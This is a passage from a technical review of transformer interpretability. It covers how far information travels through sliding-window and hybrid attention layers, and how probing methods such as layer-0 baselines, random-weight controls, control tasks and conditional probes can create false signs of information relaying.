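A real residual stream adds the attention output without first shrinking the old vector. Normalisation then rescales the sum, which is why it is treated as a weighted average. Both accounts use values of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 0.99.

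Let $P_l(d)$ be the share of the vector after layer $l$ that comes from the token $d$ positions back. Before the first layer, all of it comes from the position's own token, so $P_0(0)=1$. After that,

$$P_l(d) = \alpha\,P_{l-1}(d) + \frac{1-\alpha}{W}\sum_{j=0}^{W-1}P_{l-1}(d-j)$$

A signal from distance $d$ needs at least $\lceil d/W\rceil$ hops, and each hop costs a factor of $1-\alpha$. This gives the published bound, with an unspecified constant $C$:

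$$P_L(d) \le C\,(1-\alpha)^{\lceil d/W\rceil}$$

If the effective range ends where this factor falls to 1%, it is about $1.5W$ for $\alpha=0.95$ and $2W$ for $\alpha=0.9$. This range does not depend on the number of layers, which is the basis for the conclusion that extra depth does not help. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) cites Xiao for the milder claim that the effective range grows with depth, but more slowly than the nominal range.

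### Hops in a 32-layer model

The recursion is simple enough to solve without a bound. Trace the influence backwards from the final vector. At each layer it stays at its position with probability $\alpha$, and with probability $1-\alpha$ it hops to a random position in the window. The number of hops $N$ over $L$ layers therefore follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(N=k)=\binom{L}{k}(1-\alpha)^k\alpha^{L-k}$$

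With 32 layers, as in Llama 2-7B, and $\alpha=0.95$, influence makes $32\times0.05=1.6$ hops on average. About 19% of it never leaves the position, and another 33% makes exactly one hop. The table shows the rest for a large window. Its third column is smaller than its second because an average hop covers only half a window.

| Hops $k$ | Share making at least $k$ hops | Share from too far back for $k-1$ hops | $(1-\alpha)^k$ |
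|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 32% (beyond $W$) | 0.25% |
| 3 | 21% | 7% (beyond $2W$) | 0.0125% |
| 4 | 7% | 0.8% (beyond $3W$) | 0.0006% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.07% (beyond $4W$) | 0.00003% |

The last column is far too small to describe the total. It gives the probability that $k$ particular layers all hop, but any of the 32 layers can hop, and there are 496 ways to choose two of them. *LT2* defines $P$ as the influence of the token at one distance, so the bound applies to a single position and is less alarming than it looks. A token one and a half windows back has an influence of about $0.27/W$. With a window of 4,096, this is 0.0065%, well under the 0.25% in the table. But even a token half a window back, which any head can read directly, has an influence of only about $0.48/W$. Moving the source from half a window to one and a half windows away therefore reduces its influence by a little under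 half, far less than 99%.

The claim that depth makes no difference does not follow from the recursion either. The average distance from which influence arrives is

$$\frac{L(1-\alpha)(W-1)}{2}$$

which grows in proportion to the number of layers. It is about $0.8W$ for 32 layers and $3.2W$ for 128. The constant $C$ conceals this, because it would have to increase with depth for the bound to hold at every distance.

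Xiao's practical conclusion still holds for models of ordinary depth. In the 32-layer example, two thirds of the influence comes from within one window and more than 99% from within three, although the nominal reach is 32 windows. How quickly influence fades with distance depends heavily on $\alpha$, whose value the argument assumes. The share of influence that travels at least two hops is 84% at $\alpha=0.9$ but only 4% at $\alpha=0.99$.

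Both accounts also treat the case without a residual path, where $\alpha$ is zero and information hops at every layer. For this case they give an effective range of $0.58\,W\sqrt{L}$, which is two standard deviations of the distance travelled. This measures the width of the band from which influence arrives, but not how far back the band lies. A causal window extends only backwards, so each hop moves the band's centre back by $(W-1)/2$ on average. After 32 layers the centre is about $16W$ back, while the formula gives $3.3W$. *LT2* includes the shifted centre in its equation but still reports the width as the range. *SoLA-Vision* (2026) derives the square-root law in work on images, for windows that extend equally in both directions. The law is a sound measure of reach for such windows because the centre stays in place.

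Averaging alone would therefore give distant tokens influence and leave recent tokens with almost none. In Xiao's model, the residual path keeps the influence close.

### What uniform averaging leaves out

The weakest assumption is that heads average their window evenly. A previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on one position, and an induction head can do the same at a much greater distance. A head that selects one position out of 4,096 copies that position's content at close to full weight, whereas an even average would give it a weight of 1/4,096. Feedforward blocks can then amplify that content. A later head may also easily recover even a small share of a vector if it lies along a direction that little else uses, so the size of the share that reaches a position is a poor measure of how much information the head can get from it.

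Theoretical work also suggests that useful heads select. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, studied how many parameters a transformer needs to compute a function to within an error $\varepsilon$. Attention can cheaply retrieve the token with the highest score. To retrieve the one with the $k$-th highest score among $T$ tokens, where $k$ is at least 2 and much smaller than $T$, the feedforward blocks need at least on the order of

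$$\varepsilon^{\,1-\frac{T-k-1}{n+1}}$$

parameters, where $n$ is the embedding dimension of the head. For 100 tokens, the second-highest score and a dimension of 10, halving the error multiplies this minimum by about 226. Reading any position other than the top-scoring one is thus very expensive on long inputs.

Yu and colleagues then track each position's information set, the input tokens whose content is still available there after a given layer. At the start it contains only the position's own token. In each layer it can absorb the sets of the positions that score highest in its heads, so with one head it can at most double. (They also allow for heads that gather the whole text or a fixed set of positions.) The number of parameters needed depends not on distance but on decoding what a position has stored, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{1-|I|d/E}$ parameters for $|I|$ tokens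 of dimension $d$ in a vector of dimension $E$. This number stays small while the stored tokens fit in the vector and rises steeply once they don't. Unlike Xiao's model, which limits a relay by the number of hops, this theory limits it by how much a position has to hold.

Yu and colleagues also prove that gathering information at intermediate tokens can greatly reduce the number of parameters a transformer needs. Their example task is finding the smallest value of a score over all pairs of tokens. In a two-layer transformer, each token can find its best partner in the first layer, and the second layer then compares the results. This takes one head per layer and about $1/\varepsilon$ parameters. A single-layer transformer needs a number of parameters that grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent that increases with the length of the text. They checked the framework on small synthetic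 tasks and say that its relevance to real models needs further validation.

### Recovering a code after its source has gone

DeLise and Cromelin tested five pretrained models for the kind of fading that Xiao's argument predicts. A model normally stores the keys and values of every earlier position for later heads to use. DeLise and Cromelin kept only those of the latest 512 positions, without retraining the models. Each text stated a secret code, continued with filler and ended by asking for the code, which the model had to pick from four candidates. Once the code's keys and values were discarded, the model could answer only from what later positions had stored about it. As a control, the models processed just the last 512 tokens from scratch, and their accuracy was near the 25% expected by chance.

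At the first position where the final token could no longer read the code directly, accuracy was 32% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5 3B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. All five had scored 100% one position earlier, so discarding old tokens did not in itself break the weaker models. With a longer introductory phrase and the code eight positions further out, both Qwen models were near chance and Llama fell to 56%, while Mistral still scored 89% and Glimmer 96%.

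A harder version placed the code up to 256 tokens outside the last window, about one and a half windows from the end. An earlier instruction specified which marker the code would follow. When fewer than 512 tokens of filler separated the instruction from the marker, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. With 512 to 1,024 tokens of filler, they averaged 62.9% and 39.9%. The other three models stayed close to chance.

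Glimmer's results rule out complete fading at about the distance where Xiao's formula reaches 1% for $\alpha=0.95$, but a chain of two hops could produce them. Even when the code is 256 tokens outside the last window, a filler token in the first half of that window can read the code directly, and the final position can read that token. Identifying one of four codes also takes only two bits. Training with sliding windows may teach a model to relay, since the published designs of Mistral and Glimmer both include them, but the five models differ in many other ways. The experiment also removed the direct route, so it doesn't show how much a model relays when it can still read the source.

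### Hybrids of full and local attention

Many recent models combine full-attention layers with sliding-window, or local, layers. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model that begins with a full-attention layer and adds another after every three local layers. Replacing full layers with local ones in that proportion made the model worse, even with an attention sink, a position that absorbs spare attention weight. Giving the local layers more key and value heads brought the model's performance close to that of the full-attention version. Because the first layer uses full attention, the vectors that every local layer reads may already contain information from the whole text. A local layer can then get distant content from a neighbouring token that obtained it by a direct read, so relaying and direct reading can work together.

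The most detailed evidence for direct reading comes from Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They trained a full-attention transformer and six hybrids that alternate full-attention layers with layers that need less compute. In three of the hybrids, those layers use sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. In the other three, they are recurrent layers (Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet), which update a fixed-size summary token by token. In principle, that summary can carry information over any distance. They trained all seven models on texts of up to about 16,000 tokens.

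In one test, they limited either the full-attention layers or the other layers of hybrid models to roughly the last 2,048 tokens, then measured how well each model predicted words that depend on distant context. They selected words that Llama 3.1 8B predicts much better from the full text than from a nearby chunk. Limiting the full-attention layers raised the error sharply in every hybrid, while limiting the other layers changed it little.

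The second half of that result is informative only for the recurrent hybrids, because a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens loses practically nothing under a limit of 2,048. In the recurrent hybrids, the small effect suggests that the summaries carried little usable information from further back. The first half is more informative, because even with every layer limited to 2,048 tokens, a chain of hops through the models' 18 layers could in principle still cross the whole text. The sharp rise in error means that relays did not make up for the lost direct reads. But the models had full attention throughout training, so training did not require them to learn such chains. The test also leaves relays over shorter distances intact.

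### The needle probe

Qiao and colleagues then trained layer-wise probes on a needle-in-a-haystack task. They hid a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for golden-crystal is: 31415923" in about 16,000 tokens of repeated filler and ended the text with a question about the number. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression on the final token's vector to identify which of eight numbers the text contained, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. They used 10,000 texts and held back a fifth of them for testing.

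In the hybrids, the accuracy rises almost entirely at full-attention layers in the middle of the network. Layer numbering starts at 0, and the hybrids' odd-numbered layers use full attention.

| Model | Largest one-layer rise | At layer | Highest accuracy | At layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention only | 47.7% to 95.3% | 10 | 95.3% | 10 |
| Window 128 | 33.1% to 76.6% | 9 | 85.0% | 13 |
| Window 512 | 28.3% to 86.2% | 9 | 87.3% | 11 |
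| Window 2,048 | 32.6% to 69.0% | 9 | 72.8% | 11 |
| Lightning Attention | 23.0% to 67.0% | 9 | 89.1% | 11 |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% to 61.7% | 11 | 78.2% | 13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 27.1% to 74.4% | 9 | 77.5% | 13 |

After the first layer, no local or recurrent layer raises accuracy by more than 5.7 points, and from layer 10 on, each one lowers it. In the model with a window of 128, for example, accuracy drops from 76.6% at layer 9 to 61.5% at layer 10.

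If the tokens of the question had first collected the number and then passed it to the final token, a local layer could have produced a large rise in accuracy. A recurrent layer could also have produced one, by delivering the number from anywhere in the text. The probe showed no large rise at either kind of layer, which is good evidence that the last step to the final token is a read by a full-attention head. In the model with only full attention, accuracy climbs from 16.5% to 47.7% at layer 9 and to 95.3% at layer 10. As with the split words, this curve fits either a relay or a direct read.

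Probe accuracy also depends on the classifier. On the same vectors from layer 10 of the full-attention model, a small neural network reached 91.2%, a random forest 18.4% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 13.8%. Comparing layers using the same classifier is more informative than any single accuracy figure.

### Large windows and late retrieval heads

Qiao and colleagues' hybrid designs all predicted ordinary short text about equally well, but early in training the model with a 2,048-token window lagged clearly behind on words that depend on distant context. The designs converged only after much more training. The 18-layer hybrids have nine local layers, so a 2,048-token window gives them a nominal reach of 18,423 tokens, more than the longest training text, while a 128-token window gives 1,143. If stacked windows carried information far, the larger window should have helped with long texts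 from the start.

The group explains this by how retrieval heads form. These are attention heads that attend from a question to the relevant place far back in the text. The group identified the two strongest in each trained model and traced them back through training. In the model with the largest window, these heads' attention stayed spread out longer, and their weights took longer to settle. In a separate run of 4,000 steps, that model's top retrieval head received little effective training until about step 1,500. With smaller windows, the training signal reached such heads much earlier.

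A large window already covers most of what helps to predict the next word, so a full-attention head gains little from looking further back. The group checked how far useful context extends by measuring how strongly Llama 3.1 8B's predictions respond to tokens at each distance. The response was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens and flat beyond that. They call the effect "Large-Window Laziness". Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2026), in *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, found the same pattern in a hybrid of sliding-window and recurrent layers and in models that alternate local and full attention. They also found that too small a window hurts performance on short texts, and they got the best results by randomly varying the window size during training.

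Changing only the full-attention layers supports the same conclusion. Qiao and colleagues removed the positional encoding from these layers in the hybrid with a 128-token window. In a model with 0.66 billion parameters, the average score on eight retrieval tasks rose from 65.9% to 82.3%, and performance on short texts stayed the same. The full-attention layers had evidently been limiting long-range retrieval.

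The late emergence of retrieval heads in training is only indirect evidence against relaying. It shows that a model with a wide local window learns long-range reading slowly, but not what its local layers do with the information inside that window.

### Local work before a long read

Defenders of relaying can first reply that these models are small. Those in the restriction and probing tests have 217 million parameters, half of them in the embeddings, and the largest in the study has 665 million. Qiao and colleagues list two limitations: the models' size, and their training on long texts from the start, when developers usually begin with short ones.

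The second reply concerns the read-out position. To find the magic number for golden-crystal, a head at the final token has to locate that number. It can do this if the number's position carries a trace of "golden-crystal", just as B carries a trace of A in the sequence A B C A. Local layers could put the trace there. A probe at the final token would miss this step. It would show a gain only when the full-attention head makes its long read, and the curve would look the same if the local layers had done nothing. A probe at the number's position could detect the trace, and activation patching there would test whether the later head uses it.

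Evidence from larger hybrid models suggests that recurrent layers prepare long-range reads, in this case at the position that does the reading. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave models a dictionary of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for one value. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, has three recurrent layers for every full-attention layer. When they stopped the network after each layer in turn, the answer first became available at one full-attention layer. They then replaced the output of the three recurrent layers just before it, at the final position only, with the output from a prompt that asked about another item. The model then gave the other item's value in 99% of cases.

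Those recurrent layers mainly shape the full-attention head's query, which determines where the head attends. When the query was computed without them, the head found the right entry in only about half of the prompts, while keys computed without them worked almost as well. The full-attention layer then reads the dictionary entry directly. The name of the requested item appears again a few tokens before the end of the prompt, so the recurrent layers may have carried it only a short distance. Removing those recurrent layers left accuracy at 100% in this test because later layers compensated, but accuracy fell to 13% in the 0.8-billion-parameter version.

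Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a similar division of labour in questions that need two facts, such as where a ball is when the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. In four hybrids, recurrent layers carried information about Alice to a full-attention layer, where a few heads used it to find the garden. In one, Nemotron-H, full attention accounted for 95% of the step from "Alice" to the answer, though it makes up only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens. In four of seven hybrids, though, recurrent layers after the last full-attention layer could still look up a fact in their own summaries. Changing the stored fact multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7.

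Recurrent summaries pass from token to token inside a single layer, so they are not relays in the sense of the split-word experiments. They are also poor at exact recall on their own. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports that exact retrieval fell to zero when researchers kept only the summaries and discarded what full attention had stored. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that disabling full attention harms retrieval more, while disabling the recurrent layers harms general text prediction more. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which also studies added layers that mix neighbouring tokens, puts the limit for recall from the input without attention at a few hundred tokens.

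In these hybrid models, the full-attention layers do most of the long-range reading. It is much less clear what the local layers store in the tokens around the source, because the interventions and probes that favour direct reading mostly examine the final token.

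## The view that the pattern comes from the probe

In the split-word experiments, a layer-wise probe and activation patching agreed about when Llama 2-7B rebuilds a word. Many probe curves have no patching results to check them against, and a curve alone can show a signal that starts near its source and spreads along the text even when the model relays nothing. Researchers have documented several ways this can happen, often in older models, and each has a control that removes part of the problem.

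### A false relay

Take a label with two equally frequent values, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, that belongs to an earlier token, such as singular or plural. Suppose that every layer reads the label directly from that token and adds the same amount $s$ of it to the residual stream at the read-out position. After $l$ layers, the stream along that direction holds

$$x_l = l\,s\,y + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

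where $\varepsilon$ is noise from everything else at that position. The best probe guesses the label from the sign of $x_l$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(ls)$, where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Now suppose there are two such labels, one from a token two positions back with $s=0.5$ and one from a token five positions back with $s=0.2$, as if heads gave distant tokens less weight.

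| Layer | Two tokens back | Five tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 58% |
| 2 | 84% | 66% |
| 3 | 93% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% |
| 5 | 99% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |

The near label reaches 84% at layer 2 and the far one at layer 5. On a chart of accuracy by distance and layer, the 84% line advances one token per layer, as it would if a chain of previous-token heads passed the labels along, even though no intermediate position took part. If strength falls as $s=1/d$ for a source $d$ tokens back, the line advances at this rate at every distance, because $\Phi(l/d)$ reaches 84% exactly when $l=d$.

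Saturation strengthens the illusion. From layer 5 on, the near curve is flat at the ceiling, although the near signal keeps growing as fast as before. The far curve is still climbing, so the activity seems to have moved from the near source to the far one. Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to the accuracies before plotting them turns both columns into straight lines that start at zero.

The apparent speed also depends on the threshold. Raising it to 97.7%, or two standard deviations instead of one, makes the labels cross at layers 4 and 10 and halves the speed. Researchers can distinguish a direct read from a true chain of one-token hops by checking the early layers. In a chain, the far label cannot reach the read-out position before layer 5, so accuracy stays at 50% until then, whereas a direct read already gives 58% at layer 1. This difference is easy to notice with 1,000 test sentences, where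 the standard error is 1.6 points, but could be mistaken for chance with 100, where the standard error is 5 points.

This check cannot settle every case. As with the split words, long-range heads may sit in deeper layers and delay direct reads, and a relay with long hops can deliver its signal early. The check also assumes constant noise. If the noise variance also grows by one unit per layer, accuracy becomes $\Phi(s\sqrt{l})$, and the labels cross 84% at layers 4 and 25. The front then slows down with distance, as a diffusing signal would.

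### Neighbouring words that predict each other

In ordinary text, a token's embedding gives a probe clues about neighbouring words before the model has run any layers. For example, a plural noun is likely to follow "these", and "New" is likely to come before "York". Such clues tend to be strongest between adjacent words, so a probe that decodes the properties of surrounding words can show a local pattern even when attention has moved no information between tokens.

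Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, measured how much of the benefit of context nearby words can explain. They probed ELMo, a 2018 model with two recurrent layers that read the sentence in both directions, on tasks such as labelling parts of speech, phrases and grammatical roles. They also trained a probe on only fixed word vectors and a small convolution, a trained filter that takes in one word on each side. Averaged over the tasks, this closed 72% of the gap between a probe on the single word's vector and a probe on ELMo. Widening the filter to two words on each side closed 79% of the gap and matched ELMo on labelling phrases. A probe can therefore perform much better with context even when most of the improvement comes from the adjacent words.

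ELMo carried information further than the convolutions did. When eight tokens separated two grammatically linked words, the probe's score for labelling the link was only 7 points lower than for adjacent words, while the convolutions' scores fell quickly with distance. The convolution is also trained on the task's labels, so its score measures how well nearby words can predict those labels. A plain linear probe would find less than this in a single embedding.

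A probe that decodes a neighbour's identity should be compared with a guess from the current token alone, rather than with chance. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) gives an example with transformers that keep a record of the text in one stream and predict the next token in another. Probes on the top layer of the record predicted the next token with a loss of 4.8 to 5.4 nats. A bigram baseline, which uses only how often one token follows another, has a loss of 5.24 nats, so the record added little or nothing.

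Another solution is to remove the clues from the text. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, generated sentences of the form "The lawyer questioned the judge", with 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing in each task. For the task of predicting the subject's number, they used only past-tense verbs, which have the same form for singular and plural. As a check, they trained the same classifiers on fixed word vectors, and these classifiers were at chance on every word except the one whose property they were predicting. Classifiers trained on vectors from the first GPT, a left-to-right transformer with 12 layers, were at chance on every token before that word, as the causal mask requires.

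Without the clues, probes could still decode the subject's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly from GPT's final layer at the tokens after the subject. At the object noun ("judge"), they recovered more about the subject than about the object. The pattern hardly changed when Klafka and Ettinger lengthened the sentences with relative clauses and adjectives. Probes were less accurate at identifying which of 30 nouns was the subject, scoring far above chance but well below 100%.

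*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) applies a similar check to newer language models modified to use attention in both directions. Probes on the other words could identify a target word's meaning only when the model had processed the words together, and their accuracy was otherwise no better than chance.

These balanced designs rule out word statistics as the explanation, but not direct reads. They also work best with short, artificial sentences, because nobody can balance every clue in natural text.

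A probe that compares pairs of words can itself be biased towards short distances. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2-7B and BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions. A structural probe is a linear map trained so that the distance between two words' vectors matches the number of grammatical links between them. The researchers put adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks", which moves the two words apart without changing their grammatical link. Three words of distance lowered the probes' accuracy on that link by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictability of the words made little difference.

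Sentences in which one clause interrupts another, such as "The cat that the fox chases moves", hint at the cause. The subject and verb of the innermost clause are adjacent, and distances between raw activations identified the link between them as well as the trained probes did. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute this to adjacency. Adjacent words apparently have similar vectors anyway, so such a probe partly detects closeness in the text. Filler words reveal this bias, but they can't show whether the model represents distant links less clearly or in a form that this kind of probe misses.

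### Properties already in the embedding

A probe at layer 0, which reads the embedding before any attention, is the easiest control to run. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive from negative adjectives. Accuracy was 100% at layer 0 and stayed near that level through all 26 layers. The test adjectives were not in the training set, but "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so the probe could generalise from one to the other.

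Leung then made the label depend on two words, so that "not terrible" counts as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither word determines the label alone, and a linear probe cannot combine the two from the embeddings. Probe accuracy started at exactly 50%, passed 70% at layer 4 and reached 100% at layer 8. The model must have combined the words in those layers.

An embedding can dominate a probe's output even in deep layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a toxicity probe's output back to individual features of the model. Two features from the earliest layer, each active in about half of the prompts, largely determined how the probe classified a prompt. Features of this kind explained the probe's confidence at all 25 layers, so a high score at layer 20 may still reflect single words.

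This only works if layer 0 is a fair baseline. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes for the spelling of words, points out that a test word can end in the same token as a training word. A probe for the last letter can then score well at layer 0 by recognising the token. Splitting the data by token instead of by word would prevent this.

Higher probe accuracy after layer 0 doesn't prove that information came from other tokens. The feedforward block in layer 1 can make a property of the token itself linearly readable for the first time. Comparing the probe with a lookup table from tokens to their most frequent labels would account for this, because the table uses everything the token's identity can reveal, while the layer-0 probe finds only what is linear in the embedding.

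### What an untrained network passes on

Attention mixes information between positions even with random weights. Before training, the attention scores are usually close to zero, so each head spreads its weight almost evenly over the tokens it can read. In a sentence of five words, the last position receives about a fifth of each word's value vector. A probe can pick up these traces of other words across the sentence even in an untrained model, and they are strong in short test sentences.

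The control is to run the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Tenney and colleagues did this for ELMo, keeping the word vectors and randomising the layers above them. The random network did significantly better than the word vectors alone, but the learned weights accounted for more than 70% of ELMo's advantage over those vectors.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish, turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researchers randomise the model $B$ times, probe every version and compute

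$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T$ is the probe's score. With $B=100$, the smallest possible value is just under 0.01.

They applied the test to three standard tasks. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. For this task, the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised only the layers. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and probes after the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model did slightly better than the embeddings and clearly beat the random version by its final layers.

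Other methods have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that trained and randomised Pythia models score similarly when researchers break their activations into features and rate how interpretable the features are.

Randomising all of a model's weights also removes what the embeddings learned, so the trained model can score higher because of its embeddings alone. Randomising only the layers isolates what attention and the feedforward blocks add. A trained model that scores higher than its random copy has learned something about the property, however it does so. A trained model that only matches its random copy may still use the information, and may have reached the same score in a different way.

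### Probes that learn the task themselves

The control task that Barez and colleagues recommend comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" always had the same meaningless tag. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

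On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network could have reached most of its real-tag score by memorising words, even though the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its random-tag score to 80.6% but reduced its real-tag score by only 0.1 percentage points.

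The control also changed which layer looked best.

| Vectors | Linear probe, real tags | Linear probe, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are more accurate, but probes on layer 2 are more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the layer 1 probe relies more on the identity of the words, which is easier to recognise there because layer 1 is closer to the input. If so, any property that depends strongly on the word itself will seem to belong to the early layers. The comparison also shows a weakness of the untrained-network control, because layer 2 is hardly better than a random network when judged by accuracy alone.

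*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is too unlike language. A real tagger has to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, whereas the best solution to the random task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that a random task measures only the probe. Its method trains a prompt for the language model instead of a classifier. Other tests in the paper suggested that the method does little learning itself, yet it scored 74.48% on random tags, so the model's own representations can evidently help with a random task.

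A control task for relaying has to match the source of the information. Suppose a probe at "Impressionists" decodes the number of "report". Assigning random tags to "Impressionists" would test how well the probe can memorise the word at the read-out position, while assigning them to "report" would test whether the first noun's identity had also reached that position. A low score on the second task could mean that the model passed on the noun's number but not its identity, rather than that the probe has little capacity. Klafka and Ettinger similarly could decode a subject's number better than its identity.

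*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to account for position. It trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state is. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Against the second control, mean selectivity was 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and selectivity was positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis. The same shuffle would suit studies of how far a signal spreads, since it keeps every effect of position and breaks only the link between each state and its label.

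Shuffling all labels at random is a simpler but weaker control. It tests whether a probe can fit noise, so a probe passes if it uses any real clue, however trivial. Leung's sentiment probe had high selectivity even though the answer could already be read from the embeddings. Selectivity peaked at 0.73, which implies that the shuffled probe scored 27% or less, far below the 50% expected by chance. A single shuffle is too noisy with 48 test prompts, so researchers should repeat it many times.

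### Accuracy that falls when nothing is lost

When probe accuracy falls at the source token, it may only mean that the model now stores the information in another form, as with token erasure. If accuracy also rises at a later token, the information can appear to have moved from one to the other. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes identify the token at a position easily in the earliest layers and worst in the middle half of the network. The researchers call this re-encoding, since the token's influence may persist.

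Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, used clustering instead of a trained probe to measure how much each layer's vectors reveal about the input token. They grouped the vectors of the 1,000 most frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a vector's cluster gives about its token. In a left-to-right language model, this information fell steadily with depth as the vector came to represent the next token instead. In a model trained to fill in masked words, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues suggest that the recovered information came from other tokens in the context. A dip followed by a recovery could therefore mean either that the information was re-encoded or that it returned from elsewhere.

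A drop in probe performance at the end of the network is not evidence for or against relays. In the ordinary transformer in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, the loss of a probe for the previous token rises from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, the last layer. No later attention head reads layer 12, so keeping information about the previous token there would serve no purpose.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, offer a way to separate the loss of word identity from the loss of other information. They train one probe on a baseline $B$, such as the word's embedding, and another on the baseline joined to the layer's vector $x^l$:

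$$\text{Perf}([B;\,x^l]) - \text{Perf}([B;\,\mathbf 0])$$

The vector of zeros keeps the two inputs the same size. Because the second probe always has the embedding, the conditional gain measures what the layer adds and is not reduced by what the layer has dropped. In ELMo, the plain gain over the embedding for coarse parts of speech was 0.20 bits at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. The conditional gain was 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline came from losing information that the embedding already held. In RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, part-of-speech information that is not in the embedding persisted into much deeper layers than ordinary probes had suggested.

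Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, replaced the embedding with the previous layer, to find where each layer adds something new:

$$\text{Acc}([x^l;\,x^{l-1}]) - \text{Acc}(x^{l-1})$$

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested seven BERT models, each for a different language. One task was to predict the position of a word's grammatical grandparent, the word that governs the word that governs it. On average, accuracy peaked between layers 6 and 7, but the largest gain came at layer 2. For parts of speech, about three quarters of all gains came in the first three layers. A peak in the middle of the network can thus make information seem to arrive later than it does. The order of the tasks varied between the seven models, which led Kunz and Kuhlmann to doubt how far such results generalise.

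To study distance, a researcher could use the embeddings of the last few tokens as the baseline. Any remaining gain would then point to more distant words or to computation that a linear probe cannot do. Conditional probing cannot distinguish these, and it also misses some forms of storage. If the layer records only whether the label agrees with something in the baseline, a linear probe on the joined vectors stays at chance, because recovering the label requires the kind of combination that Leung used for negation. A small neural network could recover the label, but it would also memorise more. *Character Information in Language Models* notes that its own late signal may therefore be partly old information that late layers have made linearly readable.

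### Probes that gather information themselves

Some probes read all positions at once. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several designs on Llama 3.3 70B, including the average score over all tokens, the highest score, the highest average within a moving window, and attention probes. An attention probe learns which positions to read. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes a version in which each head computes

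$$\hat y = \sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\bigl(q\cdot x_j + \beta j\bigr)\; v\cdot x_j$$

where $q$, $v$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\beta$ favours positions near one end of the text. This is one more attention layer, with a single fixed query.

Such a probe can itself move information between tokens, which is what the researcher wants to find the model doing. On a dataset of short biographies, EleutherAI's probe attended to words that indicate gender. It could find "she" anywhere in the text at layer 0, and its accuracy curve would then be flat across layers whether or not the model ever moved the information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) accordingly defines pooling probes as functions of the full context, unlike probes that read one activation.

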